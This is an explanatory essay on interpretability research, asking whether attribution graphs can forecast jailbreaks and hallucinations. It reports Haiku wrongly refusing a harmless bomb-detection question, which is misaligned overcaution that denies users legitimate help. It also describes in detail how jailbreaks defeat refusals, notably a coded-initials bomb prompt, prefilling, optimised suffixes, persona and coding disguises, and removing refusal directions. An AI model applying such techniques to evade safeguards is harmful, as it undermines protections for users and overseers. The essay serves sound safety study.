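# Can attribution graphs predict jailbreaks and hallucinations?

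## What is an attribution graph, and what would it mean for one to predict a failure?

An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal steps a language model took to produce one piece of its output on one prompt. Researchers at Anthropic published the method in March 2025 in two papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build these graphs. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

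Two of the behaviours they traced were failures. In one, a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse) led Haiku to begin explaining how to make a bomb before it refused. In the other, Haiku hallucinated, meaning that it stated a made-up answer as fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named one that other people had written. The researchers knew about both failures before they drew the graphs, so the graphs explained something that had already happened.

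In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations listed predicting unexpected behaviour in deployment among the goals of this kind of research, and compared it to a biologist predicting the course of a disease. Whether attribution graphs can make such predictions depends partly on what counts as a prediction, which in turn depends on what a graph contains.

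### From tokens to features

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. It writes one token at a time. Each pass through the network produces a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

During a pass, every token position carries a long list of numbers (the residual stream), which a stack of layers updates step by step. Attention layers move information between positions. For example, at the word "Jordan", an attention layer can bring in the fact that the previous word was "Michael". MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on each position separately. They pass its numbers through thousands of neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to it.

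We mostly can't explain a model by working out what each neuron responds to, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) adds that neurons often sit at some value other than zero, which makes it hard to tell when one is "on".

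That view has softened a little. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that around 200 neurons accounted almost completely for how the open model Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to their subjects. They also found that explanations using neurons were as compact as those using learned units, as long as they measured the neurons inside the MLP layer rather than the layer's output. But a compact explanation can still be hard to read, and Ameisen and colleagues found that learned units beat raw neurons on every measure they tried.

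Those learned units are called features. A feature is a direction or unit inside a model that is active on few inputs and often stands for a recognisable concept. To find features, researchers train a second network on the model's internal activity. The second network has many more units than its input has numbers, often 32 times as many, and training penalises having many of them active at once. As a result, only a few units are active on any given token, and each tends to specialise without researchers specifying which concepts to look for.

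Researchers then have to label each feature, using the passages on which it is most active and the tokens it makes more or less likely. Labels such as "Texas" or "say a capital" are judgement calls. For two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues could check a feature against all 10,000 possible sums, and they found that they had made numerous mistakes when labelling from text examples alone. They expected the problem to be worse where a model has dozens of slightly different features for refusing.

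### Building the graph for one prompt

Attribution graphs rest on one particular kind of second network, the cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder takes the numbers that go into an MLP layer and learns to reproduce the numbers that come out, so its features stand in for the layer's computation. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer and of every later one. If $a^{\ell'}$ is the list of feature activations at layer $\ell'$, the transcoder's imitation of the output of MLP layer $\ell$ is

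$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where each $W_{dec}$ is a learned table of weights. Writing to many layers keeps the graphs short. Models often amplify the same concept layer after layer, and with ordinary single-layer transcoders each repetition shows up as another node. Ameisen and colleagues give an average path from input to output of 2.3 steps with the cross-layer version and 3.7 without it. For Haiku they trained a transcoder with 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

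The replacement model uses these features in place of the MLP layers. Run on its own, it only roughly reproduces the original model, because small errors at one layer feed into the next and grow. The best replacement model for an 18-layer research model picked the same next token as the original in half of the test cases, which were chosen to exclude easy ones.

So for each prompt the researchers make two corrections. At every layer and position, they compute the difference between the real MLP output and its imitation, and add it back in as a constant. Each difference appears in the graph as an error node, which represents the part of the real model's computation that the features fail to reproduce. An error node influences other nodes, but nothing leads into it and nobody can say what it means. The researchers also freeze the attention patterns (which positions drew information from which)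 and some scaling factors at their values from the real model's run.

With both corrections in place, the output matches the real model's exactly on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to approximating a curve by its tangent, which is exact at one point and drifts away elsewhere. This matters for forecasting because each new prompt needs its own error nodes and attention patterns.

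Freezing the attention patterns has a large benefit: the direct effect of one feature on another becomes linear, which means that the researchers can calculate it exactly. The weight of the edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is how active the source is on this prompt, and $w_{s \to t}$ is how much each unit of that activity adds to the target's input. Written out in full, the formula is

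$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,\,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} J^{\blacktriangledown}_{c_s,\, \ell \to c_t,\, \ell_t}\, W_{enc,\,t}^{\ell_t}$$

The source sits at layer $\ell_s$ and token position $c_s$, and the target at layer $\ell_t$ and position $c_t$. The first term is what the source writes at each layer $\ell$, from its own layer up to the one before the target's. The middle term, $J^{\blacktriangledown}$, carries that contribution forward to the target through the residual stream and the frozen attention layers. The triangle marks that everything nonlinear is treated as constant. The last term is the pattern the target responds to. A positive edge excites the target and a negative edge inhibits it. A feature's input is the sum of all the edges into it, and the feature becomes active only if that input exceeds a threshold. The core of this calculation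 comes from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), which traced paths between the features of single-layer transcoders.

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". A small hypothetical graph for this prompt shows the arithmetic. It has three features, "Dallas", "Texas" and "say Austin", plus one error node. The numbers in the table are invented, and every feature has a threshold of 0.5.

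| Edge | Source activation | Effect per unit | Edge weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" to "Texas" | 4.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Error node to "Texas" | fixed | fixed | 0.4 |
| "Texas" to "say Austin" | 2.4 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| "Dallas" to "say Austin" | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

"Texas" receives 2.0 + 0.4 = 2.4, which is its activation. "Say Austin" receives 3.6 + 0.8 = 4.4. If a researcher sets "Texas" to zero, the graph implies that "say Austin" will fall from 4.4 to 0.8. If the researcher sets "Dallas" to zero instead, "Texas" receives only 0.4, which is below the threshold, and both "Texas" and "say Austin" become inactive.

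Real graphs are far bigger. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. To measure each node's influence on the output, they scale the edges into each node so that their absolute sizes sum to 1, multiply the edges along every path to the output, and add up the paths. In the invented example, "Texas" supplies 82% of the input to "say Austin" (3.6 of 4.4). "Dallas" accounts for 86% through its direct and indirect paths combined, and the remaining 14% traces back to the error node, which the graph can't explain. Pruning keeps the nodes that together carry about 80% of the influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues report that this typically removes nine nodes in ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) cut earlier in the process, computing edges only for the 7,500 most influential features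 because larger graphs fit poorly in memory.

Hundreds of nodes may still remain, many of them near-duplicates. In one prompt, the word "Digital" activated three features that respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts, but only its first letter, D, mattered for the answer. Researchers merge such features into groups by hand. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering them automatically, but no method they tried was good enough. Reading one graph takes a few hours even for a prompt of a few dozen words, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), so nobody could screen thousands of prompts this way.

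The graph is a hypothesis about the real model, because it describes the replacement model. Researchers test it by raising, lowering or removing a feature's activation in the real model and seeing what changes. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on "California" features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento".

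In a broader check, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in turn on 20 prompts and compared the effect on later features with the influence that the graphs had assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is a respectable result, but part of the agreement is built in. An intervention on a feature confirms its direct edges almost automatically, because the intervention and the graph use the same weights and the same frozen attention. Knock-on effects and the final output provide a more informative test, but the replacement model tracks the real one less well as a disturbance passes through more layers. The researchers also often had to push features well below zero before the output changed.

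Other teams have been able to run such checks since May 2025, when Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for openly available models. Hanna and colleagues report that the library works on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

### What counts as a prediction

The Dallas experiments already tested one kind of prediction. A graph implied that removing one feature would weaken another, and it did. This is a prediction about an intervention, meaning it predicts what changing a feature will do on a prompt already studied. Such predictions are the usual test of whether a graph describes a real mechanism. They have limited use for someone who runs a model for the public, because users change the words of a prompt and have no access to the model's features.

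A prediction about a reworded prompt comes closer to that situation. It is a forecast of how the model's behaviour will change when someone alters a prompt already studied. Lindsey and colleagues give a clear example in their work on chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. They gave Haiku a problem that required the cosine of 23423, which it cannot work out directly, and told it that the user had already worked through the problem by hand and got 4. The step after finding the cosine was to multiply it by 5. Haiku wrote out what looked like a calculation and gave the cosine as 0.8.

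The graph traced the 0.8 to features for dividing 4 by 5, which received input from features for the user's suggested answer, 4, and for the coming multiplication by 5. Haiku had worked backwards from the user's answer to a number that would produce it. On a companion problem that needed the square root of 0.64, its graph showed a path through the square root of 64 and no dependence on the user's suggestion.

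The two graphs therefore imply that suggesting a different answer should change the cosine "calculation" but not the square root. Lindsey and colleagues changed the suggestion in both prompts. In the cosine problem, Haiku's reasoning consistently ended at whatever answer the user had proposed. In the square-root problem, it got 8 for the root of 64 every time and finished with the correct answer, despite some second-guessing.

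This was a success, and the contrast between the two problems makes it more convincing than either result alone, but it was also fairly easy. Someone who knew that models tend to agree with their users, and that Haiku can manage square roots but not large cosines, might have guessed both outcomes without a graph. Lindsey and colleagues say they had a clear guess about the result when they analysed these prompts. The graph also did not show why Haiku attended to the hint, since the method takes attention patterns as given. It could be used to predict what would happen if the hint changed on this problem, but not which other problems would lead Haiku to rely on a hint.

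Answering that last question requires predicting which new prompts will cause a failure before seeing how the model responds to them. A developer who could do this would know which jailbreaks to expect before anybody tried them, or which questions the model would answer with invented information.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, give a reason to doubt that graphs which pass intervention tests will also support forecasts of this sort. They trained 270 small models to judge strings of brackets, using training data that fitted two rules equally well: the string has as many opening as closing brackets, or the brackets nest properly. All the models judged familiar strings almost perfectly, but they disagreed with each other on new strings where the two rules give different answers, such as "))((()", which has three brackets of each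 kind but does not nest properly.

Some models had attention components that tracked nesting, and the presence of these components on familiar strings predicted well which models would apply the nesting rule to new ones. But when the researchers disabled the attention patterns, models with one common type of these components used the nesting rule more, so the components had been working against the rule. Disabling attention also had only weakly related effects on familiar and new strings, with a correlation of 0.24.

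So a method can succeed at interventions and fail at forecasting, or the reverse. These were toy models on artificial tasks, and the forecasts were about which of many models would follow a rule, whereas a jailbreak forecast is about which of many prompts will jailbreak one model. Still, the result shows that forecasting needs its own test. Li and colleagues also cite an encouraging case from a language model. A team led by Wes Gurnee, studying how a model handles a counting task, inspected its attention patterns, proposed a specific way it could fail, and used that proposal to construct a "visual illusion" for the model.

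### Detection, and what a fair test needs

Detection, unlike prediction, flags a failure while it happens or afterward, using signs in the model's activity or output. For example, *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) builds graphs with circuit tracing for selected tokens of reasoning that a model has already written, to catch reasoning that misrepresents how the model got its answer. Detection can be very useful, but someone has to supply the prompt and run the model first.

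The boundary is not perfectly sharp. Developers can run a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, at the last token of a prompt, before the answer begins. The result comes early enough to block a bad answer, but too late for them to learn beforehand which prompts to worry about.

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether knowing a model's mechanism for a task helps predict if its answers to altered prompts will be correct. The team chose tasks whose mechanisms were already at least partly known, such as deciding whether a price falls between two limits. They then changed irrelevant details of the prompts, for instance replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. Their best method checks whether the model still computes the intermediate quantities that the known mechanism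 requires. On altered prompts, it beat both the model's own confidence and ordinary probes, with an average gain of 13.84% in AUROC over earlier methods. This is good evidence that knowledge of a mechanism can carry over to new prompts. However, the team located the mechanisms with a technique other than attribution graphs, so the result is not evidence about those graphs. The method also has to run the model on each prompt before it can score it.

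AUROC, the standard score for such work, is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen failure higher than a randomly chosen non-failure. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. As Huang and colleagues note, AUROC depends only on ranking, so it doesn't reflect how rare failures are. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 prompts in 1,000 cause a failure. A detector with an AUROC of about 0.96 might catch 18 of the 20 and wrongly flag a tenth of the other 980, so 98 of its 116 alarms would be false.

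A claim to predict failures on unseen prompts therefore has to meet four conditions. The forecast has to be fixed before the model runs, so that it can't be adjusted in hindsight. The prompts have to be new, not light rewordings of the ones that suggested the mechanism. The reader needs the base rate, meaning how often the model fails anyway, because "this prompt will fail" is an easy forecast if most prompts do. Finally, the graph has to predict better than a simpler method. If reading the prompt's wording works as well as studying the graph, the graph may help explain failures, but it hasn't improved the forecast.

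*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf et al., 2026) describes a very similar competition about mathematics. An entrant's program receives an olympiad-level problem, a model that solved it, and a type of alteration, such as new side lengths for a triangle. The program must predict whether the model will still solve the altered versions. The organisers keep the 30 test problems on their own servers, and entries run without an internet connection. Half of all the problems have never appeared online. Testing at least eight models on the 30 problems gives about 240 test cases.

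The organisers also tested simple methods using one of the top-ranked open models. Guessing scores 50%. A probe on the model's internal activations reached 58% (±7.5 points), so it was barely distinguishable from chance. A classifier that used signals of the model's confidence while it wrote out its reasoning reached 69% (±10 points). A method based on attribution graphs would have to beat 69% before we could credit its accuracy to the graphs.

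## Why did Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse too late in the jailbreak that was traced?

When someone asks Haiku directly how to make a bomb, it refuses from the first word of its reply. The jailbreak that Lindsey and colleagues traced hid the word "bomb" in a simple code. Haiku decoded it, wrote a sentence of instructions and only then refused. This is a delayed refusal, one that begins after the model has started to comply.

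*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* argues that Haiku did not connect "bomb" with "how to make one" until its own reply had put the two together, and that by then it was partway through a sentence it was very likely to finish. The first claim has better experimental support than the second.

### How Haiku normally refuses

Haiku's refusals usually begin with "I", so the researchers graphed what led the model to produce that word, as a stand-in for the decision to refuse. In the graph for the direct request, the word "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons. These combine with the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb, which activate features for requests about dangerous weapons. Those weapons-request features, together with features that mark the text as a user's request to an assistant, activate general harmful-request and refusal features, which make "I" a more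 likely output.

The jailbreak depends on whether the model combines "bomb" with "make". Because features have activation thresholds, a feature for making a bomb can stay inactive if other features represent a bomb and a request for instructions only at different tokens.

The researchers tested the refusal chain more fully on a milder example. Haiku refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed, although it will advertise either one alone. In the graph, features for the danger of mixing the two activate the harmful-request features, which then lead to the refusal. The graph also contains features for warning the user, but the refusal features and the features for the assistant role inhibit them.

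The researchers suppressed each group in turn and recorded Haiku's most likely reply:

- Without the features for the danger of mixing, Haiku wrote the advertisement. It did add a warning later on, because the researchers had not suppressed anything on the words of its own reply.
- Without the harmful-request features, it wrote something closer to a public safety notice. The knowledge of the danger was still there, but it no longer led to a refusal.
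- Without the features that mark a conversation between a user and an assistant, Haiku opened with a warning.

The last result is the most informative because it is hard to guess without the graph. Removing the assistant features produced an immediate warning, although one would expect it to weaken the refusal. This makes sense only if something had been holding the warning back. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that training pushed Haiku so strongly toward its stock refusal that the refusal displaced a more useful response.

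To see how far this pattern extends, they drew graphs for 200 harmful prompts from Sorry Bench, a public collection, and ranked the features by average influence. Several dozen features were consistently influential when Haiku refused. These features were also strongly connected to each other in the transcoder's global weights, which estimate how features affect one another across all prompts.

The features fell into two broad kinds. Some respond to a particular harmful concept, such as a backdoor in computer hacking, mostly in ordinary text. These feed into others that respond to many kinds of harmful request, typically in conversations with an assistant. Transcoders trained only on ordinary text had very few refusal features. The researchers therefore suggested that a model first learns about many separate harms from its general training data, and that later training as an assistant connects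 them to form a general "harmful request" signal. The refusal features also formed several loose groups based on their outputs, so refusal is probably more complicated than a single yes-or-no switch.

This makes it plausible that the chain in the bomb example is typical of Haiku's refusals. It doesn't yet help forecast jailbreaks, because the analysis describes only prompts that Haiku refused. To forecast them, we would want to know whether these features are reliably weaker on harmful prompts that Haiku answers.

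### How the code got past the refusal

The jailbreak prompt hid the word in the initials of an innocent-looking phrase. It told Haiku to put the letters together and explain how to make what they spelled, answering immediately without reasoning step by step. The prompt was only partly effective, and jailbreaks often work on one model but not others. Haiku dates from October 2024, so newer models may well respond differently. The case was also selected from the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

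Haiku began its response with the decoded word, but the graph suggests that the model had not yet identified the topic. Several groups of features each handled a piece of the spelling. One group combined the first word of the phrase with the instruction to take initials, and promoted outputs starting with "B". Each group separately raised the score of the right output, and nothing in the graph combined the letters into a representation of a bomb.

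Haiku's spelling mistakes fit this explanation. It almost always got the first three letters right, but about 10% of the time it misspelled the word, for example as "BOMH", which would be odd if it had already identified the word. Consistent with these errors, one cluster of features for the letter B in the graph did not raise the score of the correct output as it should have.

Once the word was part of the text, Haiku no longer had to decode anything. Features for bombs and explosives became active, as did features for a request for instructions, but features for making a bomb did not. Haiku then restated the request, and the graphs for those words show mostly copying and grammar, with no strong path toward a refusal.

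A graph displays only active features, so it could not show why the refusal features stayed largely inactive, and the researchers searched for likely candidates by hand. They found two features that seemed related to harmful requests or refusals, which on the decoded word reached about 30% and 10% of their highest activation on the direct request. Two more, which became active just before the reply began, reached only about 2%.

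Lindsey and colleagues proposed that the attention layers had failed to combine "bomb" with "how to make". To test this, they supplied the missing combination by switching on one "make a bomb" feature at the decoded word, at 10 times the activation it reached later in the reply. Harmful-request features became active, and the probability that Haiku would continue with "I" rose from almost zero to 85%. In the sample they show, Haiku refused immediately.

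They then did the same with features that respond to the word "bomb" more generally, over a range of strengths. Even at 50 times strength, the probability of an immediate refusal reached only 6%, although in one sample Haiku stopped and refused before finishing its first sentence.

The comparison makes the result persuasive, because steering the model strongly toward the topic of bombs had much less effect than steering it toward making one. But the intervention used 10 times the feature's later activation, so it shows that the feature can trigger a refusal but not that a normal level of activation would have been enough. The refusal also appeared only when the researchers let attention patterns change in response to the intervention, so part of the route from the feature to the refusal lies outside the graph.

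### Why recognition did not stop the reply

When Haiku restated the request in its reply, two features that represent making a bomb reached about 80% of their activation on the direct request, where they had led Haiku to refuse immediately. This time, that activation was not enough to make a refusal likely, and the probability that Haiku would start refusing at the end of the restated request was only about 5%.

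The late combination of "bomb" and "make" explains only part of the delay, because Haiku kept going even after it had combined them. According to Lindsey and colleagues, its tendency to refuse was then competing with a tendency to complete the explanation it had begun.

After Haiku wrote the first verb of the instructions, about 30% of completions still avoided giving details, for example by referring vaguely to chemicals and then declining to say more. Once Haiku had named the first ingredient, it almost always kept listing ingredients until the end of the sentence or clause. The researchers examined the plausible alternatives at each position and found that the probability of continuing the list was usually above 99%.

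Anthropic's public summary of the research describes this as a tension between grammatical coherence and safety mechanisms. That reading is reasonable, but the probabilities show only that Haiku rarely refused in the middle of a list. A model might behave the same way because responses that begin by complying usually continue to comply, whatever their grammar. Checking whether refusal becomes more likely at a sentence break would help distinguish the two explanations.

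The refusal began with the word "However". In the graph for that word, it is promoted by harmful-request features and by "new sentence" features, which respond to full stops, for example. Another group of refusal features makes "However" less likely and "I", which would start a blunter refusal, more likely. The researchers set the "new sentence" features to zero twice, first with the attention patterns frozen at their original values, as in the graph, and then with the patterns free to change.

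| Condition | Most likely continuation | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | "However" | 59% | Haiku refuses |
| "New sentence" features at zero, attention frozen | "I" | 81% | Haiku refuses more directly |
| "New sentence" features at zero, attention free | The next step of the instructions | 98% | Haiku keeps complying |

When attention was frozen, the result of removing these features agreed with the graph. "However" lost one of its main sources of support, and the features promoting "I" became dominant. When the attention patterns could change, as they do when the model runs normally, removing the same features prevented the refusal altogether.

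Someone who relied on the graph alone would have expected the intervention to change the wording of the refusal, and would have been wrong about whether Haiku refused. The graph helped find features that mattered, but those features seem to act mainly through attention patterns, which the graph holds fixed. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later described a way to add explanations of attention patterns to these graphs.

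### What the account could forecast

Lindsey and colleagues inferred from the apparent role of the "new sentence" features that fewer sentence breaks should delay the refusal. A prompt that discouraged such breaks did make the jailbreak somewhat more effective.

This prediction about a reworded prompt was right about the direction of the effect, but the evidence for it is thin. The paper shows one transcript and gives no success rate for either version of the prompt, so a reader can't tell how large the effect was or whether the transcript was typical. The jailbreak already worked some of the time before the rewording. The extra formatting instruction might also have distracted Haiku for reasons unrelated to sentence breaks. A comparison with an irrelevant instruction of similar length would have helped to rule that out.

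The forecast also probably didn't need a graph. In its original reply, Haiku started refusing immediately after a full stop, so someone who read only that reply could have guessed that the full stop mattered and tried the same change. The trace gives a reason for the guess, and the intervention with free attention supports it, but neither shows that the graph led to a better forecast than the transcript would have.

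A result in one of the paper's side notes is harder to reconcile with this account. When the researchers changed the jailbreak slightly, for example by replacing one word of the coded phrase with another that had the same initial, Haiku refused with high probability just after restating the request. The hidden word and the question about it had not changed.

The account does not explain why the altered prompt made Haiku refuse early. Haiku still had to assemble the word from its letters, and it was still in the middle of a sentence when it refused. Either the tendency to finish a sentence is weaker than the original reply suggests, or something about the new word strengthened the refusal enough to overcome that tendency. The paper reports no graph for the altered prompt that would distinguish these possibilities. A forecast of jailbreaks has to predict the effects of small changes like this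 one, but a developer who had studied the original trace closely would have had no reason to expect the early refusal.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes another rewording with a similarly surprising result. This version gave Haiku the letters of the word directly, separated by spaces, and Haiku refused from the start. The researchers had expected this version to fall between the direct request and the successful jailbreak. Its graph looked familiar at first, with the letters leading to features for bombs, then to harmful-request features and then to "I". But the researchers found no features that seemed to be specifically about making a bomb.

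The researchers acknowledge that this appears to contradict their earlier account, in which features for bombs were not enough to cause a refusal, which also depended on features for making bombs. The jailbreak is still consistent with the "making" features being one route to a refusal, but they can't be the only one.

The new graph also produced a better forecast than the original. The word "make" had little influence in it, which implied that Haiku would refuse even if the user asked how to detect a bomb. Haiku did refuse, and its reply wrongly implied that the user wanted to create one. When the researchers asked the same harmless question using the code from the successful jailbreak, Haiku answered in full. It also answered when they asked the question plainly, but refused when they put spaces between the letters of "bomb".

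Few people would have predicted from the wording alone that Haiku would refuse a safety question, so the graph seems to have helped here. It led the researchers to discover that the spaced-out spelling made Haiku more likely to refuse than an ordinary question did, and they confirmed this by comparing its replies to different prompts. The evidence is still preliminary. Anthropic asks readers to treat these updates like experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting, and the forecast was again about a small change to a prompt already studied.

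The follow-up also found a problem with feature labels. Judging by their published example texts, a few features in the new graph seemed to be about making bombs. When the researchers tried more varied text, one of these features also responded to usernames and computer code that contained the word "bomb". They had sorted the features using a different set of examples, so this did not change their reading of the graph. But the explanation of the original jailbreak depends on telling "bomb" features from "making a bomb" features, and the two are easy to confuse when the set of examples is narrow.

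The graph did not show why the spacing made Haiku refuse. One "bomb" feature fed several of the harmful-request features, but it was even more active on the plain question about detecting a bomb, which Haiku answered. When the researchers ignored that feature and traced the early harmful-request features back further, they mostly reached error nodes. They speculate that the spacing resembles jailbreaks Haiku had learned to refuse in training, but they found no feature for disguised text to support this. Without knowing the cause, they could predict that Haiku would refuse another question spaced this way, but not which other disguises would make it refuse.

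## Do other jailbreaks work the same way?

The explanation of Haiku's delayed refusal is that Haiku did not detect the harmful request until its own reply had put the pieces together, and that it was unlikely to stop once it had begun to comply. A jailbreak could depend on only one of these. For instance, a model might detect the harm immediately and comply anyway.

Most evidence about other jailbreaks comes from methods other than attribution graphs and from openly available models, many of them small or a few years old. It suggests momentum is common. Recognition varies much more, between kinds of jailbreak and between models given the same kind.

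### Why a reply that starts badly tends to continue

Researchers had documented momentum before anyone traced Haiku. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) compared chat models with their base versions, which had no safety training. The team paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers and measured how differently the two versions predicted each token of an answer. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so safety training had mostly changed how replies begin, which the team calls shallow safety alignment.

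A little probability shows why training might stop there. If $x$ is the request and $h$ is a harmful answer whose first token is $h_1$, then

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can make the whole answer very unlikely by shrinking only the first factor, the probability of the first token. The second factor, the probability of the rest of the answer given that token, can stay as high as it was. Ordinary training does little to lower it, because people who write example replies don't write ones that start to help and then refuse, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces the harmful openings that training would penalize.

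Qi and colleagues checked this by writing the opening of the model's reply themselves, a technique called prefilling. The base version of Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its replies had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". The chat version normally gave no harmful answers, but it gave them to 42.1% of the requests when its replies had to start with the first five tokens of a harmful answer.

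They then trained the chat version further on 256 harmful requests. In half of the training cases, the refusal came after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, so the model was also trained to refuse partway through an answer. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on the same set of requests.

| Attack | Before extra training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
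| Prefilling 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The last two attacks don't write any of the reply for the model. An optimised suffix is a string that an automated search adds to the request, usually to make an agreeable opening more likely. Varying the sampling settings gives the model more chances to start with something other than a refusal. The extra training helped against both, which suggests they also depend partly on momentum. But suffixes still worked about half as often as before, so they may also exploit something else.

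The protection also weakened with longer openings. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) gave models the openings of harmful answers, which averaged over 3,500 tokens in full, and checked the next 50 tokens for a refusal. After 500 tokens of a harmful answer, Gemma 2 9B refused 0.4% of requests from one standard collection, while a version trained to refuse midway refused 58.1%. Claude Sonnet 4, a larger Anthropic model from 2025, refused fewer than 25% after 100 tokens.

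By this standard, Haiku was unusual in refusing at all once it had started to answer. Most of these models did not, so Haiku's refusal after a sentence may not generalise to other models. The comparison is imperfect, because another model wrote the prefilled text and a refusal after the 50-token window would not have counted.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the models could still refuse. Chat models read special tokens that mark where the assistant's turn begins. When the researchers inserted those tokens again in the middle of a harmful reply, Claude Sonnet 4 refused over 95% of the time, even 500 tokens into the reply. The content of the conversation was the same, so refusal depended heavily on whether the model seemed to be starting a reply or continuing one.

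The previous section left open whether Haiku kept going for grammatical reasons or because replies that begin by complying usually continue that way. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) offers some evidence for the second, broader explanation. In a small model without safety training, Kwon blocked attention from the early part of a reply to its prefilled opening. Harmful continuations fell from 64% to 25%, but stayed at 64% when Kwon blocked a similar amount of attention elsewhere. This model had no trained refusal for the opening to defeat, so the opening's effect seems to come from the ordinary tendency to continue a text as it began.

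Kwon also restored a signal for harm over different parts of a stretch of reply containing the prefilled words and 18 further tokens. Restoring it over the first half brought back refusal in 42% of cases, as much as restoring it throughout. Restoring it over the second half did so in only 6%, even at double strength. These results come from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but they are consistent with the Haiku trace, in which the beginning of the reply also matters most.

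The strength of momentum also depends on training. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) describes another method that trains models to refuse after harmful openings. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that, between positions 20 and 100 of a reply, a staged version of safety training suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as the standard version. A forecast based on one model's momentum may therefore fail for a model with different training, including the next version of the same product.

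### Recognising harm without refusing

Testing the recognition claim requires a way to measure whether a model has registered harm, separately from whether it refuses. Researchers usually look for a direction in the residual stream. They average the model's activations over a set of harmful prompts, subtract the average over harmless ones, and scale the result to length 1:

$$v = \frac{\bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}$$

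A new prompt can then be scored by how far its activations point along $v$. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found such a direction in 13 open chat models. Removing it largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) that this direction is distinct from the model's judgement that a request is harmful. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes a few formatting tokens later. Harmful requests formed a cluster at the end of the request whether or not the model refused them, while at the end of the prompt, requests clustered by whether the model refused.

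To test the difference, they added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, pushing activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction left it at "No". The directions clearly have different effects, but the second result is less informative than it looks, because "No" is also a refusal word and the refusal direction might have promoted it whatever the model's judgement was. A reader raised a related objection in the discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a summary of the paper, and the researchers agreed that the direction may mostly elicit refusal words.

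The clustering result doesn't depend on that test, and it means a jailbreak can succeed without hiding the harm from the model. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreaks generally lowered the refusal signal, but the harmfulness signal stayed high for some of them. On prompts that use persuasion, a detector based on Qwen2's harmfulness signal was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier.

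Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured both signals for three families of successful jailbreak, before the reply and during its first 32 tokens. Their results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Family | Harmfulness before the reply | Refusal before the reply | Harmfulness during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to adopt a persona | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| Rewriting the request to sound innocent | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
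| Disguising the request as a coding task | Near zero | Suppressed | Moderate |

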